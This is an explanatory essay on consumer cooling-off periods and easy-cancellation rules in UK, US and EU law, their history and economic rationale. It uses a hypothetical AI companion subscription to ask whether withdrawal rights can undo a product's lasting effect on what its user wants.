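# Consumer cooling-off rights and easy-cancellation rules as models of reversibility

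## What withdrawal windows and cancellation rights are

Consumer law in many countries gives buyers a cooling-off period, a few days after signing in which they can cancel certain contracts without giving a reason. Legislators wrote the first such rules in the 1960s and 1970s to deal with door-to-door selling, and later extended them to sales by post, telephone and internet. Newer rules require companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. Both kinds of rule let people reverse a choice, which makes them a possible model for other choices people may need to reverse, including the decision to use an AI system that affects what its users believe and want.

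In a typical case, a salesman spends an evening in a woman's kitchen and leaves with her signature on a contract for $450 worth of pots and pans, payable at a few dollars a week. The next morning she adds up the payments, realizes she would never have bought the set in a shop, and mails a notice of cancellation. She owes nothing, and the seller takes back the pans. The sale, though not the cancellation, comes from 1971 testimony to American regulators by Kenan Heise, who edited a consumer column at a Chicago newspaper. The law professor Sovern reprints the testimony in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014).

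In a contrasting hypothetical case, a woman who has just moved to a new city subscribes to an AI companion, a chatbot designed for ongoing personal conversation, and has 14 days to withdraw. She plans to use it until she makes some friends. By the tenth day she talks to it every evening, has turned down two invitations, and no longer much wants to make friends. She knows she can withdraw but doesn't want to, and her right to do so expires on the fourteenth day. Had she known on the first day how this would go, she would not have subscribed.

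Unlike the pans, which sat in their box overnight and had no effect on their buyer, ten days of conversation changed what the subscriber wanted. Her legal route out of the subscription depended on her wanting to cancel.

### Undoing, ending and waiting

A **withdrawal window**, or cooling-off period, is a fixed period after a contract is made in which the buyer may undo it without giving a reason. If she does, she returns the goods, the seller refunds her money, and both end up roughly where they were before the contract. A buyer who changes her mind even a day after the period ends has lost the right.

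A **cancellation right** is the right to end a continuing contract, such as a subscription, going forward. A gym member who cancels in June stops owing fees, but the gym keeps what she paid from January to May. The right usually lasts as long as the contract does. An **easy-cancellation rule**, often called click-to-cancel, requires the company to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up.

British hire purchase illustrates both rights. Under a hire-purchase agreement, the customer takes the goods home immediately, pays in instalments and owns them only at the end. Since 1938 a hirer had been able to return the goods and end the agreement early, provided he paid at least half the total price. In February 1964 the trade minister, Edward Heath, asked the House of Commons to add a withdrawal window for agreements signed at home. His speech in Hansard (1964), the official record of Parliament,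 describes both rights. If the total price was £200, a hirer who withdrew within the window would get his deposit back and owe nothing. A hirer who had paid £60 and then used the 1938 right would return the goods and pay another £40. American statutes often say "right to cancel" when they mean withdrawal.

A **waiting period** is a delay before the product or treatment is delivered, such as the one several US states impose on gun purchases. A buyer who changes their mind during the delay can just not come back, because there is nothing yet to undo.

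Sellers can turn a withdrawal window into a waiting period by holding on to the goods until it closes. Lord Drumalbyn, the minister who took the 1964 legislation through the House of Lords, suggested this for traders who were unsure of a customer, in the debate printed as Hansard's *Hire-Purchase (No. 2) Bill*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair trading, similarly said that, outside emergencies, a seller who performs the contract before the window closes carries the risk that the buyer will withdraw. Plunkett and Van Alst (2009) quote that statement in *Cooling-Off Rule Regulatory Review*, a submission for the National Consumer Law Center. They explain that a buyer can return a vacuum cleaner but not a service that a contractor has already performed. If she had to pay for the service, the contractor could defeat her right to withdraw by starting work at once. On their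 reading, she owes nothing, and the completed work stays in place.

### From the Molony report to distance selling

For most of their history, English and American law treated a signature as final. The idea of a short cancellation period had reached Parliament by 1961, when an MP asked the government to let people revoke hire-purchase contracts within four days (Hansard, 1961). Ministers were then waiting for a report from the consumer protection committee they had set up in July 1959 under the barrister J. T. Molony. The committee reported in July 1962.

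The Molony committee reluctantly recommended a 72-hour cooling-off period. In a passage Sovern quotes, its members called it "novel and not inherently attractive" to stop responsible adults from making a binding bargain on the spot. They accepted the idea because they considered most of the people they wanted to protect ignorant and credulous, and the sellers unscrupulous. They also foresaw that a salesman ready to deceive a customer would be just as ready to deceive the finance company about what had happened and when.

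Parliament acted on the recommendation in the Hire-Purchase Act 1964, which took effect on 1 January 1965, according to *Hire-Purchase Reformed*. As Heath described the scheme, the finance company had to post the customer a copy of the agreement, and the customer then had three days, starting the day after it arrived, to send a letter of cancellation. The copy had to be posted because a salesman could play tricks with one handed over at the door.

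The scheme covered only agreements signed away from trade premises. In the Lords, Lord Lucas of Chilworth asked why a man who signs for a £2,000 car at home should have four days to cancel when a man who signs for the same car in a showroom has none. Drumalbyn conceded that shops have glib salesmen too, but argued that a general right would disturb an enormous number of ordinary sales to address an abuse concentrated in doorstep selling.

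The Act dealt with less of the problem than its supporters hoped. It excluded credit sales of £30 or less, and one MP complained that most articles sold on the doorstep cost less than that, so buyers had a false sense of security (Hansard, 1965). It also excluded cash sales. Charles Morrison MP tried to extend the cancellation window to them, citing a survey of doorstep sales in 23 classes of electrical goods in which 52 per cent were for cash (Hansard, 1966).

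Sovern describes the American rules as borrowed from England. Michigan usually gets credit for the first, but the Michigan Legislature's *Home Improvement Finance Act* (1965) covers only instalment contracts for home improvements and gives the buyer only until 5 p.m. on the next business day to cancel. Michigan passed its general law on home solicitation, Act 227, in 1971.

In the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, Congress gave consumers a three-day right to rescind many transactions in which a business takes a claim on their main home as security, though not mortgages for buying or building the home. The right applied to many builders who did not think of themselves as lenders, because state law often gives a contractor an automatic claim on a house he has worked on.

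Congress also considered a law on door-to-door sales but did not pass it, so the FTC made its own rule. FTC (2012) dates the rule to 26 October 1972, while Sovern gives 1971, the year of the hearings. It took effect on 7 June 1974 (*The FTC's Door-to-Door Sales Rule*, 1975) and gives buyers three business days to cancel most sales of $25 or more. The FTC defined a door-to-door sale as any sale away from the seller's place of business, and in 1978 it confirmed that this included training courses sold at presentations in rented hotel rooms (Federal Register, 1995). State legislatures meanwhile passed hundreds of their own statutes, covering dance lessons, gym memberships and hearing aids, among other things.

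European law extended the right furthest beyond doorstep sales. A 1985 directive required member states to protect doorstep buyers, a 1997 directive extended withdrawal to distance contracts (those concluded by post, telephone or similar means), and the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive set a fourteen-day window for both. Distance buyers don't face a salesman in person, but they cannot see or handle the goods before buying, and the withdrawal window gives them something like the shop visit they missed.

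Cooling-off periods range from one business day in the first Michigan statute to three in the FTC rule, seven days for some American sales of undeveloped land, and 14 days in Europe. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, Sovern saw a "sort of arbitrariness" in these lengths and said that lawmakers simply pick dates. The arbitrariness matters little for pots and pans, where a night's sleep may be enough time to reconsider, but it matters more if the length has to be based on something that happens to the buyer.

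### What the salesmen did

The FTC's 1972 statement listed five abuses: deception to get through the door, high-pressure tactics, misrepresentation of the product, high prices for poor goods, and the nuisance of an uninvited visit. British complaints were similar.

Door-to-door sellers began with deception because they had to get into the living room. They posed as survey-takers, building inspectors or students competing for a scholarship. One American legal-aid director described a vacuum-cleaner salesman who arrived with a $5 cheque as a present for the householder. In Britain, Morrison told the Commons about a gang in bowler hats who claimed to come from the local council or the gas board.

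Morrison observed that people who have offered a visitor hospitality find it hard to turn cautious when he proves to be selling something. Richard Levin, a law student, said at the FTC hearings that a householder can't escape a salesman by walking out, as a shopper can, because the salesman would still be in his living room. Ministers in London worried especially about salesmen who called by day and got a wife's signature before she could talk to her husband. Christian White, of the Public Interest Research Group, testified about a magazine seller in Philadelphia who restarted his pitch after each of White's first two refusals. White signed to get the man out of the house. When he tried to cancel, he met threats to his credit rating and found that the company's address was false.

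Sales scripts in the congressional record show how sellers hid the price. A camera seller quoted $9.97 a year, then asked whether the family could send that sum once a month instead, to save everybody fourteen years of bookkeeping. An encyclopedia seller offered the books free and charged only for keeping them up to date, at "about 9 cents a day" for ten years, payable through a calendar bank that took dimes. The encyclopedia total, roughly $330, never appears in the excerpts that Sovern prints, and the seller then steered the family towards paying it within two years. The buyer also had no rival product at hand to compare.

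David Caplovitz, a Columbia University professor, told a Senate subcommittee that taking on several hundred dollars of debt on impulse is very different from buying a trinket on impulse. He argued that doorstep selling kept deliberation to a minimum on purchases involving large sums.

Reformers had better evidence of how these problems arose than of how common they were. The FTC cited complaint files, including the Wisconsin attorney general's, in which 670 of some 3,000 complaints concerned doorstep sales. Complaints show that a problem exists, but not what share of sales went wrong. Sovern calls the historical record murky on both how common the problem was and whether a cooling-off period could solve it.

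### The buyer's later self

In each of these abuses, whatever distorted the buyer's decision is temporary. The salesman leaves, she no longer feels pressure to be polite, and someone works out the cost. A withdrawal window lets her reconsider the contract then, so the law doesn't have to decide for her whether $450 is too much for pots and pans.

A withdrawal window suits **temporary influence**, a raised wish for a product that fades once the sales pressure or the mood has passed. The law and economics scholars Rekaiti and Van den Bergh, whom Sovern quotes, say the window works if the buyer's preferences return to normal before it closes. The doorstep cases gave lawmakers little reason to ask what happens if those preferences don't return to normal in time.

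The AI companion has caused a **preference change** in its subscriber, meaning a lasting change in what a person wants. She too can decide on the fourteenth day whether to cancel, but she will judge by preferences that the product has partly shaped, rather than by those she had when she signed up. A longer window may make this worse, since further use gives the product more time to change what she wants. A refund would not restore her earlier preferences, just as refunding paint does not remove it from the wall.

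A purchase can change what a buyer wants without harming them. New York gives people who sign up for dance lessons a right to withdraw. Some of them will come to love dancing, and nobody thinks that their new enthusiasm spoils their decision to stay. So the law cannot discount a wish just because the purchase produced it. It needs some way to distinguish the dancer from a subscriber who was harmed by the change, and letting people withdraw without giving reasons provides no information that would help.

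An observer also learns little from the fact that a buyer stays. The **use rate**, the share of people with an exit right who exercise it, is low even for doorstep contracts, the setting for which legislators designed the right. A buyer who lets the window close may be content with her purchase, she may be staying out of **inertia**, through inattention or because leaving is a nuisance, or the product may have removed her wish to leave. The seller's records look the same in all three cases. The rights in consumer law leave the decision to the buyer's later self, and how well they can serve as a model of reversibility depends on what happens when the purchase has changed that self.

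## How a withdrawal window works in law

A buyer who changes her mind can undo her contract only if a withdrawal rule covers it and she acts before the window closes. What she gets back and what she still owes depend on how much the seller has already delivered. In the United States, the FTC's door-to-door rule allows three business days, as does the Truth in Lending Act's right to rescind credit secured on the borrower's home. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive allows 14 days.

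| | US doorstep rule | Truth in Lending rescission | EU Consumer Rights Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | In-person sales away from the seller's premises | Credit secured on the borrower's main home, except loans to buy or build it | Distance and off-premises contracts, with exceptions |
| Window | Three business days | Three business days | 14 days |
| Clock starts | Day of the sale | Signing, notice or cost disclosures, whichever comes last | Delivery for goods, signing for services |
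| If the seller gives no notice | No extension in the rule | Up to three years | Up to 12 extra months |
| Refund deadline | 10 business days | 20 calendar days | 14 days |
| Performance during the window | Allowed, at the seller's risk | Forbidden | Allowed, and the buyer may owe part of the price |

### Which sales the window covers

The doorstep rule covers only sales that a seller solicits in person and closes away from the seller's own premises. The full text, in Lexaris' *16 CFR Part 429*, includes sales at fairgrounds, restaurants, workplaces and dormitory lounges, and sales during visits that the buyer invited. The price threshold is $25 in the buyer's home and $130 elsewhere. Sales made entirely by mail or telephone are exempt, as are real estate, insurance and crafts sold at fairs. The rule doesn't mention the internet, but online purchases fall outside it because nobody solicits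 the buyer in person. An American who subscribes to an AI companion through a website therefore gets no withdrawal window from this rule.

The Truth in Lending right to rescind applies only to new claims on the borrower's home. If she refinances with the same lender, she can rescind only the newly borrowed amount, because the lender already had a claim on the house for the old debt.

European law is much broader. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2022), the Consumer Rights Directive as amended to May 2022, covers contracts that a trader and a consumer make entirely at a distance, including online. It also covers off-premises contracts, including sales on promotional excursions and contracts signed in a shop straight after the trader approached the customer in the street. The Directive gives no right to withdraw to someone who walks into a shop unprompted and buys something. It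 also excludes sectors including healthcare, gambling, social services and the sale of land.

A 2019 amendment extended the Directive to some free digital services. They are covered if the consumer supplies personal data and the company uses it for anything beyond running the service and meeting its legal duties. A free chatbot would therefore be covered if its maker also used customers' data for advertising, but not if it used the data only to answer them.

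### Notice and the clock

A doorstep seller must tell the buyer aloud, in the contract and on a separate form that she can cancel. Under *§ 429.1 The Rule* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the contract must be in the same language as the sales pitch and state the right to cancel in bold next to the signature line. The seller must also provide two copies of a cancellation form with the deadline filled in. The window closes at midnight on the third business day after the sale. Saturdays count as business days, but Sundays and federal holidays do not, so a buyer who signs on a Friday evening normally has until midnight on Tuesday. A seller who skips the notice commits an unfair and deceptive practice, but the rule doesn't give the buyer more time to cancel.

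Under eCFR's *§ 1026.23 Right of rescission*, a borrower's three days to rescind a loan begin only once she has entered the contract and received both notice of her right and the main cost disclosures, such as the annual percentage rate and the total of payments. If the lender never supplies the notice or the disclosures, she can rescind for up to three years, unless she sells the home first. Every owner with the right to rescind receives two copies of the notice. If one of them rescinds, the transaction ends for all of them, so a husband or wife can undo a loan that the other still wants.

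In Europe, the start of the 14-day withdrawal period depends on what the buyer bought. For goods, it begins when she receives them, or when the last parcel arrives if the order is split, so she has the whole period to inspect them. For services and downloads, it begins on the day of the contract. A buyer who signs up for an online course that starts three weeks later will usually have lost the right to withdraw before the first lesson. Her window is meant for reconsidering the contract, and any chance to try the service is incidental.

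Member states may lengthen the window to 30 days for unsolicited home visits and sales excursions, which most resemble the old doorstep abuses. If the trader fails to tell the buyer about her right to withdraw, the window runs for another 12 months. If the trader supplies the information during those 12 months, the buyer has 14 days (or 30, where the longer window applies) from the day she receives it.

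A 2023 directive added a separate chapter with stricter duties for distance sales of financial services, such as loans and insurance. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* reproduces the text. If the seller never told the buyer about her right to withdraw, the window has no final expiry date. A seller who supplied the required information less than a day before the contract must send a reminder of the right between one and seven days after the contract. Like the posted copy in the British Act of 1964, the reminder reaches the buyer after the sales conversation. For other contracts, the Directive requires the trader to confirm the terms, including the right to withdraw, but the confirmation can arrive within seconds of the purchase.

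### Giving notice and the EU withdrawal button

Both American rules require written notice of withdrawal, which can be sent by mail or telegram. In the EU, any unequivocal statement is enough, including an email, and the buyer meets the deadline if she sends it before the window closes. But she has the burden of proving that she withdrew, which could be hard if she wrote to a company's general inbox and heard nothing back.

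Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell online have also had to offer an electronic withdrawal function, usually called the withdrawal button. This requirement comes from Article 11a, which the 2023 directive added to the Consumer Rights Directive. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Consumer Protection Law Update*, Germany proposed the requirement after trying similar interface rules at home.

To withdraw, the buyer uses a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, which must be prominent and available throughout the window. This opens a statement in which she gives or confirms her name, the contract and an electronic address for the reply. She then presses a second button, labelled "confirm withdrawal". After that, the trader must send her, without undue delay, an acknowledgement she can keep, with the content of her statement and the date and time she submitted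 it. This largely solves the problem of proving that she withdrew and when.

Withdrawing with the button required by Article 11a takes more than one click, although Mondaq's *From Checkout To Opt-Out*, a briefing for online sellers, describes it as a single-click mechanism. Legislators added a confirming step to stop people withdrawing by accident, according to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (2023). The recitals also set a general standard that withdrawing should be no more burdensome than making the contract. For example, a buyer who has already logged in should not have to identify herself again, and a trader should not make her download an app if she didn't buy through one.

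The recitals also state the aims of making buyers more aware of the right and making it simpler to use. The button can plausibly serve both, since seeing it on the account page reminds people that they can withdraw. It has no effect on someone who sees it but doesn't want to use it. It is also required only while the withdrawal window is open, unlike the easy-cancellation rules for continuing subscriptions.

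Directives take effect through national law, and member states have moved at different speeds. Governments had to pass their laws by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ directive on distance financial services contracts* (2023). France had legislated before the start date, according to BCLP's *Important changes when you contract online with EU consumers*. In Germany the duty began on time and covers streaming services and online course providers as well as shops, according to The Munich Eye's *Mandatory Online Cancellation Button Introduced for Consumers*, published the day before it took effect. Belgium missed the deadline, and Mondaq's *New European Regulations For Webshops*, written after the start date, was still advising companies there to begin preparing.

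Sellers outside the EU must also provide the button if they target EU consumers. France and Germany have provided for penalties, and Mondaq warns that a seller without the button may also face a longer withdrawal window. This is probably because the 2023 directive added the button's existence and location to the information that traders must give about withdrawal, and omitting information about withdrawal triggers the extra 12 months.

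There is still little evidence about compliance. Mondaq's *Three Months Into The EU ‘withdrawal Button’ Regime* describes operational changes among online traders and practical difficulties for British businesses in particular. It reflects the impressions of lawyers who advise sellers and doesn't measure how many websites have a working button or how many buyers have used one.

### Returning goods

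When a sale involves goods, the law can return both sides close to where they started. Under the doorstep rule, the seller must refund all payments within ten business days, return anything the buyer traded in and cancel any promissory note she signed. He also may not sell her debt to a finance company before midnight on the fifth business day, so he still holds it if she withdraws in time. The buyer must make the goods available at her home in substantially the condition in which she received them. If the seller doesn't collect them within 20 days of her notice, she can keep them. If she refuses to give them up, she remains bound by the whole contract.

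European buyers usually have to return the goods themselves, within 14 days of withdrawing. They pay the return postage unless the trader agreed to pay it or failed to mention the cost. The trader refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, but may wait until the goods arrive or the buyer proves she has sent them.

Returning goods does not undo the wear from using them. Under Article 14 of the European Union directive, the buyer owes money for lost value only if she handled the goods more than she needed to establish their nature, characteristics and functioning. Someone who tries on a €100 jacket at home and sends it back owes nothing. If she wears it to a wedding and the seller can then sell it for only €60, she may owe €40. But if the seller never told her about the right to withdraw, she owes nothing even after wearing it to the wedding. The doorstep rule has no similar deduction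 based on lost value.

Some goods lose so much value in the buyer's hands that the Directive removes the right of withdrawal altogether. A buyer cannot withdraw from a purchase of food that spoils quickly, goods made to her specifications, or goods that mix inseparably with others after delivery, such as heating oil added to a half-full tank. She also cannot withdraw from a purchase of sealed hygiene products, recordings or software once she has opened them. For recordings and software, this applies even if the disc is in perfect condition, because she could already have copied or enjoyed the contents.

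### Services the seller has already performed

A seller cannot take back a service already performed, such as a haircut or a month of tuition. The three laws treat such services differently, and for AI products this difference matters more than the length of the window.

The Truth in Lending rule prevents the problem by delaying performance. Until the window has closed and the lender is reasonably satisfied that the borrower has not rescinded, the lender may pay out money only into escrow, an account held by a third party, and no one may perform services or deliver materials under the transaction. The rule thus combines a withdrawal window with a mandatory waiting period, so a borrower who rescinds within three days usually has nothing to return.

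If the lender gave no proper notice, though, she may rescind two years later, after a contractor has put on a new roof. The lender's claim on her home becomes void, and she owes no finance charge. Within 20 days the lender must return any money or property given to anyone in connection with the transaction, including fees. She has to return what she received only after the lender has done this. Since she cannot sensibly return a roof, she pays its reasonable value instead. A court may change the order of these steps.

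Doorstep sellers may start work during the window, but on Plunkett and Van Alst's reading, a buyer who then withdraws owes nothing for that work.

Under EU law, member states must let buyers and traders carry out a contract during the withdrawal window, though they may keep older laws that stop doorstep traders from collecting payment in that time. The buyer can have a service start at once if she expressly asks for it and acknowledges that she will lose the right to withdraw once the trader has performed the contract in full. If she withdraws partway through, she pays in proportion to what the trader has supplied. For example, if she withdraws after ten days of a 30-day service that costs €30, she owes €10 and gets €20 back. If the total price was excessive, her payment is based on the service's market value, so the trader cannot keep more by inflating the price.

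The trader can charge that €10 only if he obtained her express request to start early and told her about both the right to withdraw and the part payment. Otherwise, she owes nothing for the ten days. As with the jacket, a trader who doesn't inform the buyer bears the loss.

### Digital content and the consent box

The rules are harshest on buyers of digital content that arrives without a disc or other physical carrier, such as an e-book file. The buyer loses the right to withdraw as soon as the supply begins if she has expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that she thereby loses the right, and the trader has sent her confirmation. If any of these conditions is not met, she can still withdraw and pays nothing for what she has received. If the content costs no money, the right ends when the supply begins, even if none of the conditions is met.

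The exception prevents a buyer from reading a novel in an evening and claiming a refund the next morning. But a seller can satisfy the first two conditions with a box on the checkout page. The buyer ticks it when she most wants the product, and ticking it ends the period meant to let her reconsider.

Buyers generally cannot sign the right away. Under Article 25 of the EU Consumer Rights Directive, consumers may not waive their rights, and a contract term that directly or indirectly restricts them does not bind the consumer. American law is similar in that a doorstep seller may not put a waiver in the contract. The only exception is for a buyer who contacted the seller herself because of an immediate personal emergency, and she must describe the emergency in her own handwriting. A borrower can waive rescission only for a genuine personal financial emergency. The waiver must be a signed statement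 describing the emergency, and the rule prohibits printed forms.

These bans exist because a salesman who can talk a buyer into a contract can also talk her into a waiver the same evening. The American requirements make a waiver slow and personal, so sellers cannot collect one from every customer. The European consent box is legally an exception to the right, not a waiver of it. But it has no emergency requirement and no ban on standard wording, so a seller can show it to every customer who wants to start reading or watching immediately. European buyers of downloads therefore have much less protection in practice than the general ban on waivers suggests.

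### AI subscriptions and free trials

Whether the consent box can end an AI subscriber's right depends on whether the law classes her subscription as digital content or a digital service. The Consumer Rights Directive treats a digital service as a kind of service contract, separate from digital content, and takes both definitions from Directive 2019/770. That directive's definition of a digital service includes one that lets the consumer create, process, store or access data in digital form. An AI companion fits this description much better than that of digital content, because the company keeps running a system that responds to whatever the subscriber types rather than delivering a finished file.

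If the subscription is a digital service, she keeps the right for the full 14 days even though she has used the product since the first evening. She may owe a proportionate amount for the days before she withdrew, as in the €30 example. The right would end early only if the company performed the whole contract within the window, as it would with a seven-day pass. If a court instead classed the product as digital content, ticking a box at sign-up could end the right within minutes. Companies therefore have a reason to argue that they sell digital content, especially when the product is closer to a finished item, such as a set of generated images.

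After withdrawal, the company may also close the subscriber's account. It must stop using content she created, other than personal data, unless that content relates only to her activity on the service or the company cannot reasonably separate it from other users' data. She can ask for a free, machine-readable copy of her other content. Much of a conversation with a companion would be personal data, which the Directive leaves to EU data-protection law. These provisions cover money, access and data, but not how ten days of conversation may have changed what the subscriber wants. The part payment treats those days simply as a service she received.

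Free trials raise a further problem of timing. Sofatutor, which runs online learning platforms for school pupils, offered a subscription with 30 free days. Customers could cancel at any time during the trial. If they didn't, it became a paid subscription, which renewed automatically for a fixed term when the paid period ended. An Austrian consumer association argued that customers should have a new right to withdraw when the trial became a paid contract and again at each renewal. The Austrian Supreme Court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the Directive.

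On 5 October 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a consumer who books a subscription with a free trial can in principle withdraw only once, after the initial booking, according to the summary accompanying *Judgment of the Court in Case C-565/22* (2023). She gets a new right to withdraw after the trial only if the company failed to tell her, clearly and explicitly, that she would have to pay once it ended. According to CEJE (2023), a Swiss centre that publishes notes on European law, the Court considered that a buyer who knows the price at the start already has what the right to withdraw is meant to secure, so the switch to payment is no reason to offer the right again.

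In a 30-day trial, the 14-day window therefore closes before the customer has paid anything. She can still end the trial freely until day 30. After that, a fixed paid term binds her unless the contract or national law gives her another way out. The Court's reasoning fits a learning platform whose price was the main thing a parent needed to know. It fits the companion subscriber less well, because she could have known the price from the first day without knowing how the product would affect her.

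Britain planned a more generous rule. RPC's *Last chance saloon*, published shortly after the Sofatutor ruling, describes proposed legislation that would give subscribers one cooling-off period at the start of a free trial, another when the trial ended, and further ones when the subscription renewed. A customer could therefore reconsider even after using the product for months.

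## Why a few days' delay should improve a purchase

Lawmakers have seldom explained why a few days should help a buyer. The EU's 2002 directive on distance sales of financial services says only that consumers need a withdrawal right for "optimum protection". The Munich law professor Horst Eidenmüller, in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), objects that this gives no reason. Scholars of law and economics have tried to supply one. They see the withdrawal period as a way to undo purchases that cost more than they are worth to the buyer, so they ask why she makes such a purchase and what must happen in those few days for her to notice.

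### Judgment, monopoly and information

Rekaiti and Van den Bergh (2000) give three reasons for a cooling-off period. Pressure or surprise may have distorted the buyer's judgment. The buyer may have had no other seller to turn to at the time. Or the seller may have known much more about the product than the buyer did.

A buyer whose judgment was distorted needs time and little else. One night was enough for the woman with the $450 pans.

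Even a calm buyer can pay too much when she faces a single seller. Economists call this a situational monopoly. A shop that charges $450 for pans that cost $200 across the street will lose customers, but a salesman in the buyer's kitchen has no competitor nearby. Michel and Stenzel (2019), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, give television infomercials as another example. A cooling-off period ends the monopoly because the buyer can find the $200 set in a shop the next day and return the expensive one. It helps her less if the shops sell nothing comparable, and not at all if she doesn't look.

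Whether a window helps with unequal information depends on the product. Eidenmüller uses a standard division into search, experience and credence goods. Buyers can judge a search good, such as loose fruit, by looking at it, so they don't need a window. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant dinner, only by consuming it. They cannot fully judge a credence good, such as a lawyer's advice, even afterwards, so they learn nothing useful before the deadline. Distance selling turns many search goods, such as jackets, into experience goods.

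Hoeppner's *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2014) gives a similar list in its abstract. According to the earlier literature it summarizes, cooling-off periods curb the abuse of market power, reduce problems caused by hidden product characteristics and promote consumer choice. Their main drawback is moral hazard, since people who can return a purchase may take less care in choosing it or looking after it.

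### How fast the influence fades

The argument from distorted judgment depends on the buyer's preferences returning to their earlier state once the seller has gone. Rekaiti and Van den Bergh set this condition, as does Eidenmüller. Michel and Stenzel quote a similar view from Consumer Affairs Victoria, an Australian regulator, which considered cooling-off periods best suited to cases where people change their minds fairly quickly, such as purchases made in an emotional state.

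Much depends on how quickly the influence of a sales pitch fades. Suppose a product costs $100 and its settled value, meaning what it is worth to the buyer in her ordinary frame of mind, is $60. The pitch temporarily adds $60, so on the evening of the sale she values the product at $120 and buys it. Withdrawing would get her $100 back but take time and trouble that she values at $10, so she withdraws once the product is worth less than $90 to her. That happens when the pitch's influence has fallen below $30.

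If the influence halves every day, it falls to $30 after one day, and a three-day window gives the buyer enough time to change her mind and return the product. If it halves every five days, it falls to $30 after five days, so she keeps the product under a three-day window and returns it under a fourteen-day one. The product's value to her on day *t*, in dollars, is 60 + 60 × 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the number of days the influence takes to halve.

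Exit cost matters as much as speed. The table shows when the same buyer becomes willing to withdraw.

| Exit cost | She withdraws when her value falls below | Influence halves daily | Influence halves every five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | After 0.6 days | After 2.9 days |
| $10 | $90 | After 1 day | After 5 days |
| $30 | $70 | After 2.6 days | After 12.9 days |
| $40 or more | $60 or less | Never | Never |

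If the influence fades slowly, three days is just long enough for the buyer to change her mind when withdrawing is free, but she needs almost fourteen days when the exit cost is $30. Lawmakers can therefore protect her by lengthening the window or by making withdrawal easier, as the EU did with its withdrawal button. At an exit cost of $40, a longer window doesn't help, because even after the influence has gone completely, she gains nothing by spending $40 to get $100 back instead of keeping a product worth $60 to her.

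The seller can also delay her withdrawal by contacting her again. If the influence halves every five days and his phone call on the fourth day restores it in full, she won't be ready to withdraw until the ninth. The calculation also assumes that the settled value stays at $60. If using the product raised it above $90, she would never withdraw, however long the window.

### Cold days and catalogue orders

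Economists have some evidence that people buy things on a passing wish and later change their minds. Much of it concerns **projection bias**, in which people understand that their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin collected evidence of the bias from several domains and built a formal model of it in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*.

In the model, a person predicts how much she will value something in a future state by taking a weighted average of its value to her now, *u*(now), and its true value to her then, *u*(later). Her prediction is α × *u*(now) + (1 − α) × *u*(later). The bias, α, runs from zero, for someone who predicts perfectly, to one, for someone who assumes she will always feel as she does today. Suppose α is one half and a parka is worth $120 to a customer on a cold day and $40 on a mild one. On a cold day, she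 predicts that it will be worth $80 to her when the weather turns mild, twice its true value then.

Loewenstein and colleagues show that the bias can lead to misguided purchases of durable goods, because buyers treat a momentary enthusiasm as if it will last for years. They also show that it leads people who form habits to spend too much early in life and, as time passes, to decide to spend more than they had planned. A few days' delay doesn't prevent this overspending, because these people's tastes change in ways they didn't foresee and don't change back.

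In the best-known field test of projection bias, *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang found that customers were more likely to return cold-weather items ordered on colder days. They estimated that when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the probability of a return rose by 3.95 percent. This is what we would expect if the cold made people overvalue a coat and they sent it back once the weather had changed. If the cold had merely reminded people that they needed a coat, coats ordered on cold days should have been no more likely to come back than others.

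That is a small proportional increase. If customers normally returned 150 of every 1,000 coats, for example, they would return about 156 of every 1,000 ordered on the colder day. The figure probably understates how many people misjudged, since some customers who regretted their coats will have kept them. The study supports the idea that a passing state can produce a purchase and that an exit right can undo it. It offers only indirect support for doorstep rules, because the weather changes on its own, while a salesman is trying to make the customer's wish to buy last.

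Passing conditions influence expensive purchases too. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, by Busse and colleagues, used data on more than 40 million vehicle transactions and four million house purchases. It found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car, in ways that standard theory cannot explain. The study did not measure how many of these buyers would have wanted their money back two weeks later.

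Insurance comes closer to a withdrawal right, because a customer can reverse the decision. Michel and Stenzel cite a 2018 study by Chang and colleagues, who found that daily air pollution affected people's decisions both to buy health insurance and to cancel it. Chang and colleagues favoured projection bias or salience as the explanation, meaning that people give too much weight to whatever has their attention that day. This complicates the case for withdrawal windows a little, because if someone buys insurance when the air is dirty and cancels it when the air is clean, both decisions depend on a passing state. Waiting lets her reconsider the purchase, but her later decision isn't always better.

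### Why sellers might improve, and why they might not

A withdrawal window could also help buyers who never use it, by changing how sellers behave. In an ordinary market, sellers compete for marginal buyers, who would go elsewhere if the price were slightly higher or the product slightly worse. A shop usually offers everyone the same terms, so a minority of alert customers protects the inattentive ones too.

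Rekaiti and Van den Bergh apply this reasoning to withdrawal and conclude that a right few buyers exercise gives sellers little reason to improve. Suppose a high-pressure pitch sells 100 sets of pans a month and an honest one sells 60. The seller makes $200 on each set, and each withdrawal costs him that profit plus $50 to collect the pans. If four of the 100 buyers withdraw, within the 2 to 5 percent range Eidenmüller gives for doorstep sales, the high-pressure pitch earns $19,000 and the honest one $12,000. The honest pitch earns more only if more than 32 of the 100 buyers withdraw.

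But a low use rate doesn't prove that sellers are ignoring the right. If sellers already treated customers well because they feared withdrawals, few people would have reason to withdraw. The argument is strongest where there is separate evidence of bad selling, as there was in American and British doorstep sales.

*Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection*, by Inderst and Ottaviani, gives a more hopeful account. It studies a seller who advises a customer on whether a product suits her. He profits if she buys, so she has good reason to distrust his advice. If he lets her cancel on generous terms and loses money on cancelled sales, he has less to gain from talking her into an unsuitable product, and his advice becomes more believable.

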